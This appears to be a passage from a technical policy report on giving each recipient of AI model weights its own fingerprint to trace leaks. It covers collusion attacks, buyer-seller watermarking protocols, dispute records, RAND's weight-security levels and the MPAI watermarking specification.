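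With a long enough fingerprinting code, colluders are very unlikely to incriminate an innocent recipient by accident. Peikert and colleagues' proof that short codes fail assumes that the developer always accuses somebody, but a real developer can accuse nobody if the evidence is too weak.

Colluders are more dangerous if they have stolen the developer's list of codewords and know where each bit is in the weights. They can then pick an innocent recipient and copy that person's bit wherever their own copies differ. If the codewords are random and 0s and 1s are equally common, the leaked copy agrees with each codeword at this share of positions:

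| Number of colluders | Chosen victim | Each colluder | Other innocent recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 56.3% | 50% |

With two colluders, the victim looks as guilty as they do, and with three or more, the victim looks guiltier. The Tardos code's limit on false accusations doesn't cover this attack, because its proof assumes that innocent recipients' codewords didn't influence the leaked copy. Keeping the codewords secret therefore protects innocent recipients as well as the developer.

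### The customer's rights problem

A developer who makes every marked copy can also leak one and blame its recipient. Researchers call this the customer's rights problem. Even if the rest of the company is honest, one employee with the original weights and the list of codewords could rebuild a recipient's copy and leak it, perhaps to hide a leak of their own.

The problem also helps guilty recipients, who can claim that the developer leaked the copy. *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Waidner, 1997) explains that the developer can't refute this to an outsider, because the developer could have made everything in the leaked copy.

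Honest mistakes can also put the blame on an innocent recipient. If a clerk swaps two files before sending them, each recipient gets the other's copy, and even a perfect reading of the fingerprint leads to the wrong recipient. If one codeword in a thousand is recorded under the wrong name, about one leak in a thousand will be traced to the wrong recipient. Chance matches would cause errors equally often with 1,000 recipients and a one-in-a-million false-match rate for each. Reading the fingerprints more accurately wouldn't bring the total error rate below one in a thousand.

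### Hiding the recipient's signature in the copy

In 1996 Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter proposed asymmetric fingerprinting, in which only the recipient sees the finished copy. The copy contains evidence that the developer couldn't have created alone.

Pfitzmann and Waidner's version uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate for a given text but that anyone can check with the matching public key. Without the pseudonyms that they added to keep buyers anonymous, it works roughly like this:

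1. The recipient creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key.
2. The developer and the recipient agree on a text that describes the delivery.
3. The recipient signs the text but doesn't reveal the signature. Instead, it sends the developer a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, and a zero-knowledge proof that the envelope contains a valid signature.
4. Their computers carry out a joint calculation. The developer supplies the unmarked data, and the recipient supplies the signature. The recipient gets a copy with the signature embedded in it, while the developer gets only a record of the delivery.
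5. If the copy leaks, the developer extracts the signature from it.
6. An independent arbiter checks the signature against the text and the recipient's public key.

Until the leak, the developer has the signature only in a sealed envelope, so it can't plant the signature in another copy. A clerical mistake also does less harm, because the signature shows whose key made it. And since the signed text describes one delivery, the developer can't use the same signature to accuse the recipient of leaking something else.

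Pfitzmann and Waidner guarantee that an arbiter won't find an honest buyer guilty, but only if the buyer keeps the purchased data secret. A thief who steals the copy also gets the signature, and Pfitzmann and Waidner leave that possibility for people to investigate outside the protocol.

The joint calculation is also slow. Pfitzmann and Waidner saw their constructions mainly as proof that such schemes could exist. *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-repudiation*, by Pfitzmann and Sadeghi, mentions a later design based on digital coins that was reasonably efficient but required accused buyers to take part in any trial.

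### Adding a mark without seeing it

Memon and Wong took a more practical approach in *Buyer-seller watermarking protocol based on amplitude modulation* (1999) and published a fuller version in 2001. The protocol relies on encryption that lets people do arithmetic on numbers they can't read.

In Paillier's method, for example, a tiny key can encrypt 7 to 83 and 1 to 34. Multiplying them gives 83 × 34 = 2,822, and dividing by 225 leaves a remainder of 122. The holder of the secret key decrypts 122 to 8, which is 7 + 1. Somebody who knew the 7 but saw only the encrypted 1 could therefore add the 1 as a mark without knowing its value. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody can work out the mark by trying every possibility.

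The protocol uses this to divide the secrets between the developer and the recipient:

1. An outside authority generates a random mark, encrypts it with the recipient's public key and signs the result.
2. The recipient passes the encrypted mark to the developer, who checks the authority's signature.
3. The developer embeds a different mark of its own, so that it can later look up the delivery.
4. The developer encrypts the data with the recipient's public key. It then shuffles the parts of the authority's encrypted mark into a secret order and adds them to the data.
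5. The recipient decrypts the result and gets a usable copy.
6. After a leak, the developer finds its own mark and looks up the delivery. It gives the arbiter the encrypted mark and the secret order. The recipient decrypts the mark, and the arbiter checks whether it is in the leaked copy.

The developer knows the order but can't rebuild the finished copy because it doesn't know the authority's mark. The recipient can decrypt the mark but can't simply subtract it without knowing the order.

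Poh and Martin explain in *On the (In)security of Two Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols* that the authority has to create the mark because a dishonest recipient might choose one that is easy to remove. But then everybody has to trust the authority. If it keeps a copy of the mark and gives it to the developer, the developer can frame the recipient. Choi, Sakurai and Park (2003) conclude in *Does It Need Trusted Third Party?* that Memon and Wong's protocol prevents framing only if the authority is honest and keeps no record of the marks.

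One remedy is based on a method for playing poker by computer without a trusted dealer. The authority encrypts a set of marks and sends them to the recipient, who picks one, adds a second layer of encryption and sends it back. The authority removes its layer and returns the mark, which the recipient can then decrypt. The authority never learns which mark the recipient picked.

Developers can still cheat after a real leak. Poh and Martin describe a seller who extracts the mark from a leaked copy, inserts it into a more valuable work and accuses the buyer of leaking both. To prevent this, later protocols have the buyer sign a statement that links the mark to one purchase.

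Poh and Martin showed that in two protocols from 2007, a dishonest buyer could intercept the messages and register one mark while the seller embedded another. The arbiter would then search for the wrong mark and declare the buyer innocent.

### What would change for model weights

No published system appears to apply asymmetric fingerprinting or a full buyer-seller protocol to model weights. Despite its title, *Model Copyright Protection in Buyer-seller Environment* (2023) describes a way to control who can use an image classifier, which gives correct results only when users add a specific pattern to their images. In the 2023 scheme by Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, the owner makes every marked copy and could therefore frame a recipient. The server in *ZK-Trace* could also frame a recipient.

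Marks made by adding small amounts to the weights seem to fit Memon and Wong's protocol best. The developer would first have to convert the weights to whole numbers and then find a way to reduce the size of the encrypted copy. A common Paillier key turns each number into 512 bytes, so encrypting each weight of a 70-billion-weight model separately would produce about 36 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for an ordinary copy. Packing 64 weights into each encrypted number would reduce this to about 560 gigabytes. Encrypting only the marked weights would produce much less data, but it would show the recipient which weights were marked, so the developer would have to encrypt many unmarked weights too.

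Triggers are harder because the developer has to train them into the copy. Some federated-learning schemes watermark encrypted models, so this isn't impossible, but doing it for a large language model would take enormous computing power.

A developer who never sees the finished copy also can't test it. The developer would have to run the tests described in the previous section, including the comparison of answers to dangerous requests, on other copies with similar marks, so a bad combination of marks might reach a recipient unnoticed.

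### A correct reading of a stolen copy

Even a perfect protocol traces a leak only to the recipient's copy, as with Carmine Caridi's tapes and the reused LLaMA link. If a burglar stole that copy, the recipient organisation may deserve blame for poor security, but not for deliberately leaking the model.

Dozens of employees, a cloud-hosting company and a contractor who manages the backups may all have access to one recipient's copy. A developer could narrow the search with little extra work by issuing several marked copies to the same recipient, such as one for each server. If the leaked codeword belonged to the test server's copy, investigators could concentrate on the people and companies with access to that server. They would still need other evidence to identify which of them leaked it.

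### Records that support or clear the accused

Four kinds of record can help investigators to tell a guilty recipient from an innocent one.

| Record | Supports the accusation if | Helps to clear the recipient if |
|---|---|---|
| Issue log | The recipient signed for the copy that contains the leaked codeword | The model leaked before delivery, or the recipient signed for a different copy |
| Access logs | Somebody at the recipient copied the files shortly before the leak | An intruder took them, or somebody at the developer rebuilt that copy |
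| Custody of detection keys | An outsider held a sealed copy of the keys from before delivery | The developer could have changed the keys after the leak |
| Independent reading | An outsider finds the same codeword with the original keys and threshold | The outsider finds a different codeword, or the method also finds codewords in unmarked models |

The issue log should include the checksum of each finished copy. When a copy arrives, the recipient can calculate and sign its checksum and keep an untouched backup. If the developer later accuses the recipient because of a clerical mistake, an independent examiner can read the mark in the backup and see that it differs from the mark in the leaked copy. The signed checksum shows that the recipient hasn't replaced the backup.

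The developer also needs to prove that it didn't alter the log after the leak. Peikert and colleagues describe a French political scandal of 1887 in which a watermark showed that two letters supposedly written in 1884 were on paper made in 1885. A database entry has no such physical evidence of its age, but a developer can deposit a checksum of the whole log with an outsider after each delivery. Any later change to the old entries would then produce a different checksum. This reveals backdating, but not an entry that was wrong from the start.

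Access logs are most useful when they show something their keeper would rather hide. Each side controls its own logs and could delete entries, so a recipient's clean log is weak evidence of innocence. The developer's logs should cover the original weights and the codewords as well as the marked copies, because anyone with both can recreate any recipient's copy.

A dishonest developer could choose the detection keys to produce the result it wants. In the earlier example of Uchida and colleagues' method, three weights and three secret numbers gave a sum of −0.15, which reads as a 0. Reversing the signs of the secret numbers gives 0.15, which reads as a 1. By doing this wherever a bit is wrong, the developer could make almost any model, even an unmarked one, appear to contain any recipient's codeword. The developer should therefore deposit the keys, triggers and accusation threshold with an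 outsider before sending out the first copy.

For an independent reading, the examiner should use these deposited keys and receive the leaked model mixed with other files: the unmarked original, several recipients' copies and some unrelated models. Ideally, the examiner wouldn't know which file was which or which recipient each codeword identified. If the method found a codeword in the unmarked original, its result for the leaked model would be very weak evidence.

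The examiner also has to be trustworthy. *Watermarking protocol of secure verification* warns that a malicious arbitrator could remove the mark from a disputed copy and resell it. To guard against this, the examiner could work on a computer that doesn't let anyone take the weights or keys away, with a representative of each side present.

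## Who issues marked copies of model weights today

Recipient fingerprints are useful only to developers who give weights to a limited number of outsiders. Many developers instead keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model, or publish the weights for everyone. Limited sharing usually happens under private contracts, so the public can't easily tell how common it is or whether the copies are marked.

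### Between a closed service and an open download

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts closed services with open-weight models. Anthropic runs Claude as a closed service, so it can ban accounts that misuse the model. People can run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on their own hardware, where the developer has little idea what they do with it. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also offer some open-weight models.

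There is little point in tracing the first recipient of an open model. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Even if every download had its own mark, the mark in one of these models would identify whoever first downloaded that copy, not necessarily whoever altered it. RAND, an American research organisation, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that securing specific copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

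Recipient fingerprints make more sense for the other arrangements in this table.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What a fingerprint could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | The developer and any cloud company it uses | The data centre or cloud company |
| Model on a customer's own machines | The customer | The customer |
| Research or testing under an agreement | The laboratory or evaluator | The laboratory or evaluator |
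| Sealed hardware at a customer's site | Nobody in readable form, if the hardware works | The device that somebody broke into |
| Open download | Anyone | Very little |

RAND lists the second arrangement, which it calls "on-premises deployment", among the five settings where developers need to protect weights. In this setting, a separate organisation runs the model independently. Mistral, for example, has given weights to some of its customers.

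Researchers and evaluators can do much of their work by querying a model, without a copy of its weights. But RAND notes that some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, requires direct access to the weights.

### What is known about marks in issued copies

Neither the LLaMA leak nor the Miqu leak shows a developer using recipient fingerprints, although Mistral may have done so.

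Whether any developer marks copies individually today is an open question. A developer that does so might announce it to deter leaks, tell its customers in a confidential contract, or keep quiet so that recipients don't look for the mark. A developer's public silence is therefore weak evidence that its copies are unmarked.

IP Paris (2026), a group of French engineering schools, promotes TatouAI, a technique that can mark a model before, during or after training. But a developer could use such a technique to put the same ownership watermark in every copy, so its availability doesn't show that anyone issues individually marked copies.

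### RAND's advice: fewer copies and better locks

RAND based its recommendations largely on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It describes five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the previous level. The table shows how each level deals with copies of the weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules for copies |
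|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Restrict access to the weights and log who used them |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Keep weights on servers, and block or search for copies that break the rules |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Keep a few central copies, and have several people approve each new one |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | Isolate the weights and keep them encrypted even while the model runs |
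| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network or in sealed devices |

None of the measures for these levels calls for a different mark in each copy. RAND's study is about preventing theft and leaves out planning for what to do after a model has been stolen, which is when a developer would need a fingerprint. The absence of fingerprints from its measures therefore doesn't mean that RAND considered and rejected them.

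Level 3 comes closest to addressing leaks by trusted people. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people make full copies, and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. These rules would make fingerprinting easier because someone would already have to approve and record every copy, so the developer could add a mark at that point and write its codeword in the same record. The developer could also mark the copies it keeps for its own research and public service, so that a leaked file would show which of them it came from.

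RAND also suggests a trap much like Moore's planted keys. A developer can put fake weights on a server that no employee should use and raise an alarm if anybody opens them. This can reveal an intruder before they take the real weights, but it can't show who leaked a genuine copy. Many experts consider such traps ineffective.

RAND's main alternative to giving researchers their own copies of the weights is a controlled computer, where they can run their own programs on the weights but can take out only a limited amount of data. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example, and at that rate copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A compressed or partial copy can still be useful to a thief, so RAND recommends assuming that the valuable part is at least ten times smaller than the full file. Copying a tenth of the file would still take more than 28 years. Researchers who work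 this way have no file to leak, so the developer has less need for a fingerprint.

This is harder to arrange for customers who want to run the model themselves. RAND says that no third-party service should have access to the weights at level 3, and it extends the ban to all third parties at level 4. A developer that gives customers ordinary files can't meet that standard, even if it marks the files well.

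RAND proposes hardware that lets the customer use the model without reading the weights. At level 4, this hardware uses confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor holds the decryption key and runs only approved programs. In mid-2024, RAND considered this technology promising but not ready for regular use on AI processors. At level 5, RAND expects developers to put the weights in tamper-proof devices that allow only queries and limited fine-tuning, even when the model runs on a customer's premises. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

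If such devices work, they will prevent many of the leaks that fingerprints are meant to trace. A developer could still mark the copy in each device in case somebody breaks into one. For now, a developer that gives customers readable weights has to rely on contracts, the customers' own security and perhaps fingerprints.

RAND has since applied the same approach to the ideas behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing sensitive research so that few people know all of it. It also notes that someone with access to a model's weights may be able to work out some of the techniques used to build it. A recipient could pass on those techniques without copying the file, and a fingerprint in the weights would not identify who leaked them.

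RAND describes its security levels as information for security teams, so developers don't have to follow them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to make AI security standards binding. Congress could impose them on all developers of high-risk models, the government could require them from developers that want federal business, or the industry could run its own certification scheme. If a standard required recipient fingerprints, the first option would cover the most developers, and the second would miss any that don't sell to the government.

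### What the MPAI specification measures

The standards body MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) has worked on marks in neural networks for several years. IEEE (2023), the international engineering association, adopted MPAI's first specification, which describes how to test a watermark. MPAI's *Neural Network Traceability* (2025) also covers methods for recognising a model without changing it. MPAI calls these methods "fingerprinting" and uses "watermarking" for any added mark, including what this report calls a recipient fingerprint.

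The latest specification, *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*, applies these tests to three particular techniques. MPAI (2026) published it for comment in February, and the May version names six kinds of participant:

- the architect, who designs the network;
- the trainer;
- the tracker, who supplies the marking technology;
- the distributor, who hands out the model;
- the generic user, whom the distributor intended to have it;
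- the attacker, who changes the marked model and may also be any of the others.

The MPAI (2026) specification aims, among other things, to identify both the provider and the receiver of a model, and it warns that an attacker might remove a "destination ID". It therefore allows for marks that identify recipients, but it has no procedure for issuing a different mark to each recipient or recording who received it. It mainly describes how to measure how much each technique harms the model, how well the mark survives changes and how much computation the technique needs.

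The three techniques work as follows:

- **No-Constraint Traceability** replaces the values of weights at secret positions. The tester later reads those positions and calculates how closely the values correlate with the originals.
- **Regularization Term Watermarking** is the method of Uchida and colleagues, which trains bits into a layer of the network.
- **Trigger-Based Watermarking** uses triggers, in this case images unrelated to the network's task.

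MPAI tested the three kinds of mark only on image-processing networks. All three could still be read after ten more passes of training, and they generally lasted at least until changes had badly damaged the model. For example, pruning half of the smaller classifier's weights left only 30% of its answers to the triggers correct, but also raised the network's error rate by 161%.

The first technique looks most suitable for marking many finished copies, because it needs no training. The other two each took about 500 training steps to insert a mark, and lengthened training by about 17% and 63%. Using the first technique to mark 512 weights at the latest stage tested changed the two classifiers' error rates by only 1% and 2% of their original values. With 16,144 marked weights, the smaller classifier's error rate rose to 2.75 times its original value.

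When MPAI rounded the larger classifier's weights to four bits, its error rate rose by at least 734% if it had been marked with the first technique, compared with 9.4% for the trained bits and 10% for the triggers. If the network originally misclassified about one image in ten, that increase would bring it close to random guessing. The specification doesn't explain why. Perhaps the replacement values are unusually large, which would force the other weights onto a coarser grid. A customer who rounded the weights to run the model on a cheaper machine could find that a copy marked this way no longer worked.

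### From one mark to a thousand recipients

MPAI counts a mark made with the first technique as detected if its correlation is significant at the 5% level. That threshold is reasonable for checking a single known mark, but when testing the marks of a thousand innocent recipients, about 50 would match by chance.

A developer could fix this with a stricter threshold. With 512 marked weights, an innocent recipient's correlation would typically be within about 0.04 of zero, so a threshold of about 0.21 would reduce the chance of a false match to roughly one in a million. The lowest correlation MPAI reports for this technique is 0.61, excluding the test that deliberately overwrote the marks. These measurements suggest that the technique could identify one leaker among a thousand recipients, although MPAI didn't test this.

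MPAI also inserted five marks into the same model and suggested linking them to the architect, trainer, tracker, distributor and generic user. The marks could show who handled a copy at each stage. To trace a leak, the distributor would have to give every user a different fifth mark and keep a list of them.

Unless the developer also changed unmarked weights, two recipients who colluded could compare their copies, find nearly all the marked positions and overwrite them with random values. MPAI's tests cover writing a second mark over the first, but not attacks in which recipients compare or combine their copies.

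The specification also leaves out cryptographic tools, so it has no equivalent of the buyer-seller protocols that stop a developer from framing a customer. MPAI invites proposals for further techniques, which must include a detailed description and working software.
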